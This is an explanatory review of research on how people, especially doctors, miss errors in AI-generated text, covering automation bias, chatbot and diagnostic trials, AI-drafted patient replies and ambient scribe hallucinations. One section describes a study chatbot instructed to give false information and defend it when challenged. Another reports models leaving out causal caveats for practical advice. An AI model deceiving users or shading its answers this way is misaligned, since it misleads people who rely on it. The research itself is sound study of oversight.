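In several kinds of task, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when researchers told people after each answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on matching unfamiliar faces and spotting road hazards that show this pattern. The usual explanation is that people learn how rare the targets are from being told repeatedly that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count more borderline cases as belonging to the rare category.

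Reviewers of AI text seldom get feedback confirming that a draft was accurate. People rarely tell a doctor, for example, that yesterday's notes were correct. If the tendency to check less depends on such feedback, it should be weaker in these reviewers than in laboratory volunteers. But reviewers hear nothing whether a draft was accurate or contained a fabrication that no one discovered. If they take silence as confirmation, their threshold for suspecting an error may rise anyway, and they will also believe that fabrications are rarer than they are.

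### What fluent text changes

Unlike a gauge in its red zone, a false sentence in a fluent draft may give no visible sign that something is wrong. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. The plan began correctly, with how to confirm the diagnosis and the standard pair of antifungal drugs. But in the same numbered list, the model recommended starting HIV treatment within two weeks, which a clinical trial had found to increase deaths. It also recommended relying mainly on drugs to reduce pressure in the skull, when doctors need to drain fluid. To a non-specialist, all the items look equally authoritative, and the correct ones may even make the others more believable.

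The tone of an AI's answer is not a reliable sign of when to check it, either. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models descriptions of correlations too weak to establish a cause, such as a change in a company's results after it adopts AI. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models warned that the data could not show causation in 92% to 100% of responses. When asked for practical advice about the same data, they gave the warning in 7% to 18%. A short request to reconsider the causal relationships brought it back in 71% to 100% of the cases in which Okumura tried it. The models could evidently give the warning, but usually left it out for the reader most likely to act on the answer. The experiment did not test whether people would have heeded it.

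Checking text can also take longer than producing it. Participants in Skitka's simulation could check by glancing at a gauge. A doctor without the relevant expertise would have to find and read the evidence behind each recommendation in the meningitis plan, which the chatbot wrote in seconds. Schwartz and colleagues tried asking another model, GPT-4, to assess the plan. Its response described the plan as comprehensive and cited World Health Organization guidelines in support of starting HIV treatment early, although those guidelines strongly advise against it. GPT-4 changed its assessment when they mentioned the trial, but a user who needed the model to check the plan might not know about the trial.

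Finally, people can learn where an aid fails if it only monitors three gauges. Language models handle many kinds of task, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this versatility creates an impression of general competence that hides their weak areas. For example, a chatbot's excellent cover letter is not evidence that it will give the right opening hours for a museum in Copenhagen.

### Chatbots with planted errors

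In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants, recruited at two universities, a chatbot based on GPT-4 and instructed to give false information and defend it when challenged. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, pause, copy and paste.

The participants did three kinds of task. In one, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, and the chatbot gave a wrong order with made-up reasons, such as that matches are crucial on the Moon because oxygen is scarce. In another, they summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot supplied a summary with 11 altered details, such as sneezing flushing out "cells" where the article had "particulates". In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen using suggestions that included 20 false details,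 such as wrong admission prices and places that are not in the city. Checking the ranking took common sense, checking the summary meant comparing it with the article, and checking the travel suggestions meant searching the web.

The researchers scored the summaries and travel plans by the share of planted errors that remained in them. For the survival task, they compared the ranking each person made with the chatbot to one made without it. They then looked for patterns of behaviour that went with high or low scores.

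In the travel task, people who kept more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs at a time, and edited little. People who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text afterwards. Careful users also tended to read the task first, and several said they had a rough answer in mind before they turned to the chatbot. In the survival task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item they ranked, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. One of the more independent participants asked the chatbot about conditions on the Moon and worked out the ranking from its answer.

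Nine participants in the survival task paused for a long time before typing a question to the chatbot, then adopted its answer anyway. This is the most interesting pattern, but it has the least data behind it. Liu and colleagues read the pauses as hesitation that gave way to trust. If they are right, these participants noticed that something might be wrong, but checked with the same chatbot that had made the error and had been instructed to defend its answer.

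The study is correlational, so it cannot show that copying causes people to miss errors. The link also comes partly from the scoring, because someone who pastes whole paragraphs carries over any errors in them, while someone who writes a very short summary leaves most of them out, perhaps without having noticed any. The researchers also encouraged reliance by requiring participants to use the chatbot and adjusting the tasks so that people would need its help to finish within the 15-minute limits. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often people miss fabrications in general, though many office workers also face tight deadlines and have to use particular tools.

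Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this study and 17 others in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They focus on chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer to their customers, patients or staff, who can reasonably take the answers as the organisation's own. They found little research on such chatbots in real use, so most of their evidence comes from laboratory tasks with general-purpose chatbots. It remains an open question whether people check a chatbot's answers less when an organisation such as an airline backs it.

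Their most useful contribution is to separate scepticism, verification and reliance. A user may never suspect that an answer is wrong, may suspect it but not check, may check without finding the error, or may find it and use the answer anyway. Nearly all of the studies measured whether the user relied on the answer, but fewer measured suspicion or checking directly. When someone in these experiments accepts a fabrication, it is therefore often unclear which step failed, and each failure would call for a different remedy.

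Users' own impressions may not reveal a system's errors. In one experiment, people used either a traditional search engine or one based on a language model to choose cars. The language model sometimes gave wrong product information, but its users reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

In another experiment, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with help from one of three language models and others, as a control group, with whatever resources they would normally use. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but the people they assisted did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Assisted participants would have done far better if they had given a model the full scenario and copied its answer. Uncritical acceptance of the models' answers therefore cannot have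 been the main thing that went wrong in these conversations.

### Does fluency cause the misses?

Fluent prose cannot be a necessary cause of missed fabrications. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions from an aid that produced only short prompts, and the medical students in the prescribing experiment missed many more of the dangerous prescriptions when simple alerts misled them. People using these much cruder systems had already shown most of the behavior that reviewers now show with language models.

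Fluency could still make the problem worse. The best evidence is an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues single out, in which people relied more on a language model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They also rated the answer more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained noticeable inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

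This is suggestive, but an explanation adds reasons as well as smooth sentences, and people may have responded to the reasons. A cleaner test would present the same claims in polished and in clumsy prose, with the same sources and time to check them, and count how many false claims people caught in each version. None of the 18 studies seems to have done this. One varied the chatbot's politeness and found that politeness made users less susceptible to fabrications, which the fluency theory would not lead us to expect. Older research on how ease of reading affects whether people judge a statement true covers single statements, not long drafts that somebody has a duty to check.

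Another explanation is that people in cooperative conversation seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them, as research cited by Blanchard and colleagues shows. Someone planning a trip wants an itinerary and isn't looking for errors. On this view, fluent text is harmful mainly because nothing in it prompts readers to ask whether it is true.

Signal detection theory makes the disagreement more precise. If polish makes people trust a draft more, it raises their threshold for rejecting drafts, so they reject fewer of every kind. If it removes the signs that used to distinguish careless work from careful work, it lowers their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, and changing the threshold can't make up for that. An experiment that counts only how many wrong answers people accept can't distinguish these effects. The difference also matters for remedies. In an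 experiment with 400 participants that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, a disclaimer and two other interventions seem to have changed the threshold, since they made people rely less on wrong answers in at least some conditions but mostly failed to help them tell good advice from bad.

### How far the older evidence applies

The aviation experiments probably understate how hard it is to check AI-generated text. Their participants could always see accurate gauges, so anyone who looked would find the truth. A reviewer of an AI draft may have only a memory of the conversation or a source that is itself wrong. Some fabrications, such as a plausible but invented date, are impossible to detect from the draft alone, however attentively the reviewer reads it, so the reviewer needs an independent check.

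In other respects, reviewing text may be easier, because an editor can stop, reread and telephone the source, while a pilot has to notice a failure as it happens. The 1993 participants detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task, which suggests that a reviewer with time set aside might do much better than one who fits reviews in between patients. However, this extrapolates from people watching a simulated control panel, and reading tires people differently.

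The finding about changing reliability is harder to apply to language models. Changing reliability kept the 1993 participants alert, and a language model's reliability certainly varies by subject and sometimes from day to day. But in the simulator, the display showed the malfunctions that the automated routine missed. Someone who never finds out about a chatbot's errors will experience it as constantly reliable, even if its reliability varies a lot.

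The chatbot experiments are weak in a different way, because researchers planted far more errors than a reviewer would normally meet. When the summary of a 700-word article contains eleven false details, a participant who spots one has good reason to look for others. A doctor with a good ambient scribe may sign dozens of accurate notes before a fabrication turns up. If the low-prevalence effect extends to text, the doctor is more likely to miss that fabrication than a participant is to miss any one of the eleven.

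## Doctors reviewing AI diagnoses and draft messages

Many patients now write to their doctors through portals, which are secure websites linked to their medical records. More than 100 health systems use language models to help with replies, usually by drafting an answer for a doctor or nurse to review. Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Most of the drafts in their experiment were sound, so it was closer to ordinary work than the experiment that put eleven false details into a single summary.

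### Faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. The doctors edited the drafts as they saw fit before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

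PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. One doctor corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, which is at most nine doctors per draft. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four must have edited something else and left the error in. This matters for studies of real use that count edits, because doctors may edit a draft without checking it.

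None of the four errors is a clear case of fabrication. The vaccination advice was presumably correct once, and the main problem with the two most dangerous drafts was what they left out. To fix the reply about the child, a doctor had to think of a diagnosis that the draft didn't mention. Doctors needed only to read carefully to catch the misspelled medicine, and most missed that too. But people often correct a misspelling in their heads without noticing it, so that miss is weaker evidence about their clinical judgement than the others.

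The experiment also had no group of doctors who wrote replies without drafts, so it cannot show how many of the missed errors the drafts caused. Some of the 15 doctors who let the advice about stomach viruses through might have made the same mistake on their own. The sample was also small. By a rough calculation, if 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true rate could be from about 43% to 82%.

Afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These high ratings may be a result of the missed errors as much as a cause of them, because a doctor who noticed no errors would have thought all 18 drafts were good.

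Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This fits the research on complacency. But they didn't vary the share of faulty drafts, so they can't tell from their experiment whether this was the cause or whether it was something else they mention, such as fatigue or a plausible answer making it harder to think of alternatives.

### Faulty diagnostic advice

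Doctors receive draft replies already written, but they can choose whether to ask AI for help with a diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues studied this optional use of AI in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

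The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, selected at random, had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the cases. Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

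Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the second group must have scored about 62% on those cases, some 23 points below the first group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors. The effect on those who did see them was probably larger still. Even so, by this rough estimate, the second group diagnosed most of the affected cases correctly, so doctors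 were far from following every error.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice, so it can't establish how much of the gap between the groups is harm. Part of the gap may be help that the group given wrong advice missed out on. Real harm in Qazi's trial is plausible, though, because the medical students in the prescribing experiment did worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts.

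Training did not prevent the effect, but it may have reduced it. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done.

The errors may not have had much to do with AI, either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. People may find it hard to reject advice when they are unsure of the answer, whether it comes from an AI system or a colleague.

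#### Earlier experiments with medical images

Researchers had found a similar pattern in radiology before language models were common in clinics. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

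| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, resisted wrong AI suggestions better than the others, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

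The sizes of these drops don't carry over to real screening. No working AI system produced the suggestions, nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, and no patient depended on the ratings. The very experienced group had only five members. The radiologists never rated images without a suggestion, so some of their 80% accuracy with correct suggestions may also have come from following them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 without AI to 14 with it. Very experienced readers gave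 that rating 19 times with AI and 19 times without it.

Experience therefore seems to protect doctors from false findings, though the groups were too small to show clearly by how much. It may protect them less when the system misses something. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined cancers that the AI had missed. They detected a median of 71% of these cancers on their own, but only 39% when they worked with the AI's prompts. The additional misses were omission errors, as were the most dangerous misses in Biro's experiment.

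### When the advice is right

AI advice can do good or harm only if doctors sometimes change their minds because of it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues measured the good it can do. Fifty US doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with a tired feeling in the chest and slight breathlessness, then answered four multiple-choice questions. After answering each of the first two, they read a prepared response from GPT-4. For the other two, they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked. They could then change their answers.

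Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Much of the gain came from the first question, which only 12% of doctors had answered correctly. Most had chosen a stress test within two or three days, but the right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department.

The study covered a single case. Every doctor received advice, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the question. When Goh and colleagues repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which was the most common mistake, so it could have confirmed that mistake for a doctor who consulted it then. Doctors' willingness to defer to the advice raised scores in this study but lowered them in Qazi's.

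Doctors sometimes fail to defer to AI when they should. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, or may have written poor prompts, but they didn't test either explanation.

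Researchers have long documented this kind of underreliance outside medicine. Another article in Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI could make this worse.

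AI has helped doctors most clearly in tasks where they can check its output quickly. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in these tasks because it points to a place on a screen that the doctor can then examine. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis would explain why a very accurate model added so little in the trial with written cases.

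#### Benefit and overreliance in the same experiment

Studies usually measure either the benefits or the harms of AI assistance, so the two are hard to compare. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were difficult to diagnose. In 140 consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the doctors had no assistant and no reference works. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per patient.

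The doctors' lists included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because doctors in a real clinic could look things up.

Cusacovich and colleagues measured overreliance unusually well by also running the assistant in the background of consultations without AI support, where doctors couldn't see its suggestions. They could therefore count how often doctors made the assistant's mistakes without having seen them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't.

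Many apparent cases of overreliance may therefore be mistakes that doctors would have made anyway, because some sets of symptoms mislead both people and models. The difference of 17 percentage points is the better estimate of overreliance, but it is very uncertain (P = .09). The data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in shared mistakes to an increase of 37 points. Biro's study is small and has no such comparison, so it can't be used to distinguish overreliance from mistakes doctors would have made anyway.

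The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy was 43.9 points higher, and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter, where it was 7.7 points lower. But Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors in the same study had done, with only about three unassisted attempts per case. A case could look easy just because those few doctors happened to do well, and the assisted doctors would then look worse even if the tool had no effect. The same problem exaggerates the benefit in hard cases. Some harm in easy cases is still plausible, since consulting a fallible tool could make doctors less accurate with patients they could have diagnosed alone. The researchers treat the pattern as a starting point for further work.

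### What doctors do with AI text in practice

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance among doctors treating real patients. Their trial included 2,069 participants at two busy hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, about two-thirds of them spent three or four minutes with a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter with patients who had used the chatbot by themselves than with patients who had not used it.

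Tao and colleagues compared 576 clinical notes on patients who had used the chatbot with 300 on patients who hadn't, to see whether specialists were adopting its assessments. A program they trained to tell the two groups apart did no better than chance, and the notes didn't differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's output directly.

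That conclusion is too strong. The researchers displayed the reports on patients' phones so that doctors couldn't copy them into their notes, a safeguard that a system built into the medical record would lack. A doctor can also adopt a diagnosis without copying any text. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the doctor had left that part of the note blank. Agreement this high could mean that the chatbot was usually right or that the doctors deferred to it. A program that looks for general differences between notes might also miss an occasional wrong diagnosis that passed from a report into the record. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's report doesn't have to change how doctors write, but it didn't test whether they catch the chatbot's errors.

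Staff appear to reject or rewrite most AI-drafted messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) draws on the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. That period included more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Stern, the business school of one of the researchers. Staff used the AI drafts 19.4% of the time. This share presumably counts only messages that got a reply, because the system also drafted answers to the 80% that did not. Changing the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%.

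These figures are partly reassuring, because a draft that nobody uses can't mislead a patient. But they don't show how carefully staff checked the drafts they used. Staff preferred concise, informative drafts, and a draft with a plausible error can be both. If staff discard the drafts that look wrong, the faulty drafts that remain will be the ones with errors that are hard to spot.

The New York figures are not unusual. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In trials with real patients, staff used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used before sending them. Drafts tended to be longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

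Near-universal editing in practice may be consistent with Biro's experiment, in which more than a third of doctors sent faulty drafts unedited. Clinicians in practice can ignore a draft and start again, whereas doctors in the experiment had to review every draft. Much of the editing in practice may also concern length and tone, which a doctor can fix without noticing a clinical error.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), the Dartmouth team that analysed 146,000 patient conversations compared AI drafts with clinicians' actual replies. They looked for elements such as questions about symptoms, instructions, and plans for what to do if the patient gets worse. The drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

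In one example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet. The doctor replaced this and asked whether she might be pregnant. Like the draft about stomach viruses in Biro's experiment, this draft gave a believable explanation and left out the question that mattered, but this time the doctor caught the omission.

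The comparison estimates how much a clinician would have to edit a draft to get the reply they would have written. Training the models on clinicians' preferences reduced this estimate by 26%. The comparison doesn't measure how much clinicians actually edit, and a clinician who overrelies on drafts will edit less than they should. The team left measuring doctors' editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors need to edit less than 30% of a draft's content.

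### Detection in simulations and in clinics

The New York logs and the Dartmouth comparison show how staff used and edited drafts, but not how many errors were in the messages they sent. The available detection rates therefore come from simulations, which had far more faulty outputs than a clinic is likely to tolerate.

| Experiment | Faulty AI outputs | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
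| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts (22%) | No comparison group |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions after the first ten (30%) | Right and wrong suggestions |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Main suggestion wrong in 98 of 260 consultations (38%) | Visible and hidden suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 recommendations (50%) | Original and partly faulty recommendations |

The low-prevalence effect suggests that doctors will catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic than in these experiments. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* provides some direct support. In that study, radiologists working without AI read a set of mammograms that contained far more cancers than usual. They detected a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but also wrongly flagged a markedly larger share of healthy women. Both results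 fit a lower threshold for suspecting cancer.

The effect may be weaker for text, since doctors who notice no errors won't know that errors are common. Still, participants in a study of AI drafts probably suspect that some will be faulty, and people often take more care when they know they are being watched. Both would make detection rates higher in simulations than in practice.

Other differences, however, may make participants miss more errors than doctors would in practice. Some participants may not try as hard because nobody gets hurt if they miss a blood clot in an imaginary patient. They also lack what a family doctor often knows about a real patient. A doctor who remembers that a child has diabetes will immediately be suspicious of advice about a stomach virus, and can phone the parents to ask more.

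Whether doctors detect errors more or less often in live use than in simulations therefore probably depends on the error. They are likely to detect an error less often in live use if it can be found only by reading closely, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise good draft. They may detect it more often if it clashes with what they know about the patient.

Doctors who catch a smaller share of errors may still send fewer of them to patients if fewer drafts are faulty. If drafts were faulty as often as in Biro's study, about 222 in 1,000 would contain errors, and doctors who missed two-thirds of those would send 148. If only 1% of drafts were faulty, doctors who used every draft and caught just one error in five would send eight faulty replies per 1,000 drafts. If they used only a fifth of the drafts, and were as likely to use a faulty one as a sound one, they would send about 1.6. At that rate,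 a health system that received a million messages a year would still send about 1,600 faulty replies.

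## Invented content in medical records and medical papers

A false sentence in a clinical note stays in the patient's record, where other doctors and software will read it as an account of what happened, whereas a faulty AI reply reaches one patient, who can question it. Fabrications in medical papers can last as long as those in records, because later authors build on earlier papers.

### From speech to transcript

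*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI documentation and describes how an ambient scribe works. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech recognition software turns it into a transcript labelled by speaker. A language model then selects what seems clinically relevant, arranges it under headings and drafts a note. Some products also give the model parts of the patient's existing record. The doctor edits and approves the draft, which then goes into the record.

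Researchers usually measure the first step by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) ÷ words in a correct transcript

Professional human transcribers have a word error rate of about 6%. In a test of ten systems on orthodontic records read aloud, the best commercial product had a rate of 5.4%, and an experimental system that added a language model had a rate of 3.7%. But this measure counts every word equally. One system transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as an instruction to wear it for at least ten minutes. Two wrong words barely change the error rate of a long record, but a patient who followed that instruction would get almost no treatment.

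Real consultations are harder to transcribe than a record read aloud. Transcription software makes more errors when several people speak or the room is noisy. It also makes more errors with non-native speakers of English than with native speakers, and with Black patients than with white patients. It often drops or mishears short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". If a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers "uh-uh", the transcript may contain the question without the answer. The language model then has to leave out the chest pain or guess whether the patient has it.

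Some transcription errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun" and the stomach-acid reducer pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care.

Speech recognition can also add sentences that nobody said. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% of the transcripts they made with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, contained entire invented phrases or sentences. They classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because the invented text described violence. Inventions were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech, so they affected people who speak haltingly more often. The software they tested is now several years old. Most later studies measured errors in the finished note, so they show which errors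 reach the doctor but not which step introduced them.

### From transcript to note

A note should contain less than a full transcript, so the language model has to select what to leave out, and products differ in what they omit. When researchers compared several scribes on the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent, though much of that variation may be harmless.

Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences in what they describe as the largest manual evaluation of its kind. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. O'Kane and colleagues explain that the first is a share of sentences in the notes and the second a share of sentences in the transcripts. Evaluators classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major,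 meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

These rates sound low partly because they are per sentence. If errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination and a 12% chance of containing a major one. But errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would be affected.

Invented statements in ordinary clinical language are harder to spot than "patient reports no fun". The Dutch cardiology scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described their history of cancer. The cardiologist knew they had given no such advice, but anyone who read the note later would have had no way to tell.

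Staff in an outpatient trial saw more routine fabrications. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that 47% of survey respondents had noticed hallucinations, including drug allergies, weights, blood pressures and smoking status that nobody had discussed. A fifth of them said this happened frequently. *Beyond human ears* also reports records of physical examinations that never took place. An invented normal result is especially hard to notice because most results are normal.

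An AI scribe can also copy a human mistake. In simulated consultations, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that one scribe carried 11 of an interpreter's 20 errors into the note and another carried 12. Ten of the 20 errors were in interpreting what the patient said, and one scribe copied eight of those while the other copied all ten. A doctor who relied on the same interpreter could not catch these errors from memory, because the doctor would remember the wrong version too.

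### Errors in 356 rated notes

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors in ordinary clinics at the University of California, Davis, used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how the doctors rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They looked for four kinds of error and scored each from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

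| Error in the draft | Notes affected | Notes with a score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: something from the visit that the scribe got wrong or credited to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

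Nineteen of the rated drafts (5.3%) had at least one error with a score of 4 or 5. One draft listed diabetes for a patient who did not have it, another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious (22% compared with 11%). If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that could have done serious harm.

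The omission figure is partly subjective, since it depends on what each doctor would have written, and 28 of the 64 omissions scored only 1. The other figures are probably too low, because the doctors who were supposed to catch the errors also counted them, so any error they overlooked is missing from the results. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a study that relied on the same kind of self-audit. A better test would have several reviewers compare each draft with a recording, as Taylor and colleagues suggest for future work.

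The pilot also doesn't show how many errors remained in the signed notes, because the doctors rated only the drafts. In the vendor's editing data for 960 notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. Doctors may have read the unedited notes and found nothing to correct, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But the editing data can't show whether a doctor who changes 2% of the words has unusually good drafts or hardly checks them.

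### What review corrects

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the finished versions of 200 notes from 33 specialties. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, many of which affected more than one kind of content. Of the 713 edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Far fewer involved terminology or style.

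The clinicians therefore edited the notes' content as well as their wording. One replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with "500 mg", and another changed "due to" to "likely due to". Without the second edit, the record would have presented a doctor's suspicion as an established cause. However, the comparison can't show which errors the clinicians missed, and the sample included no unedited notes.

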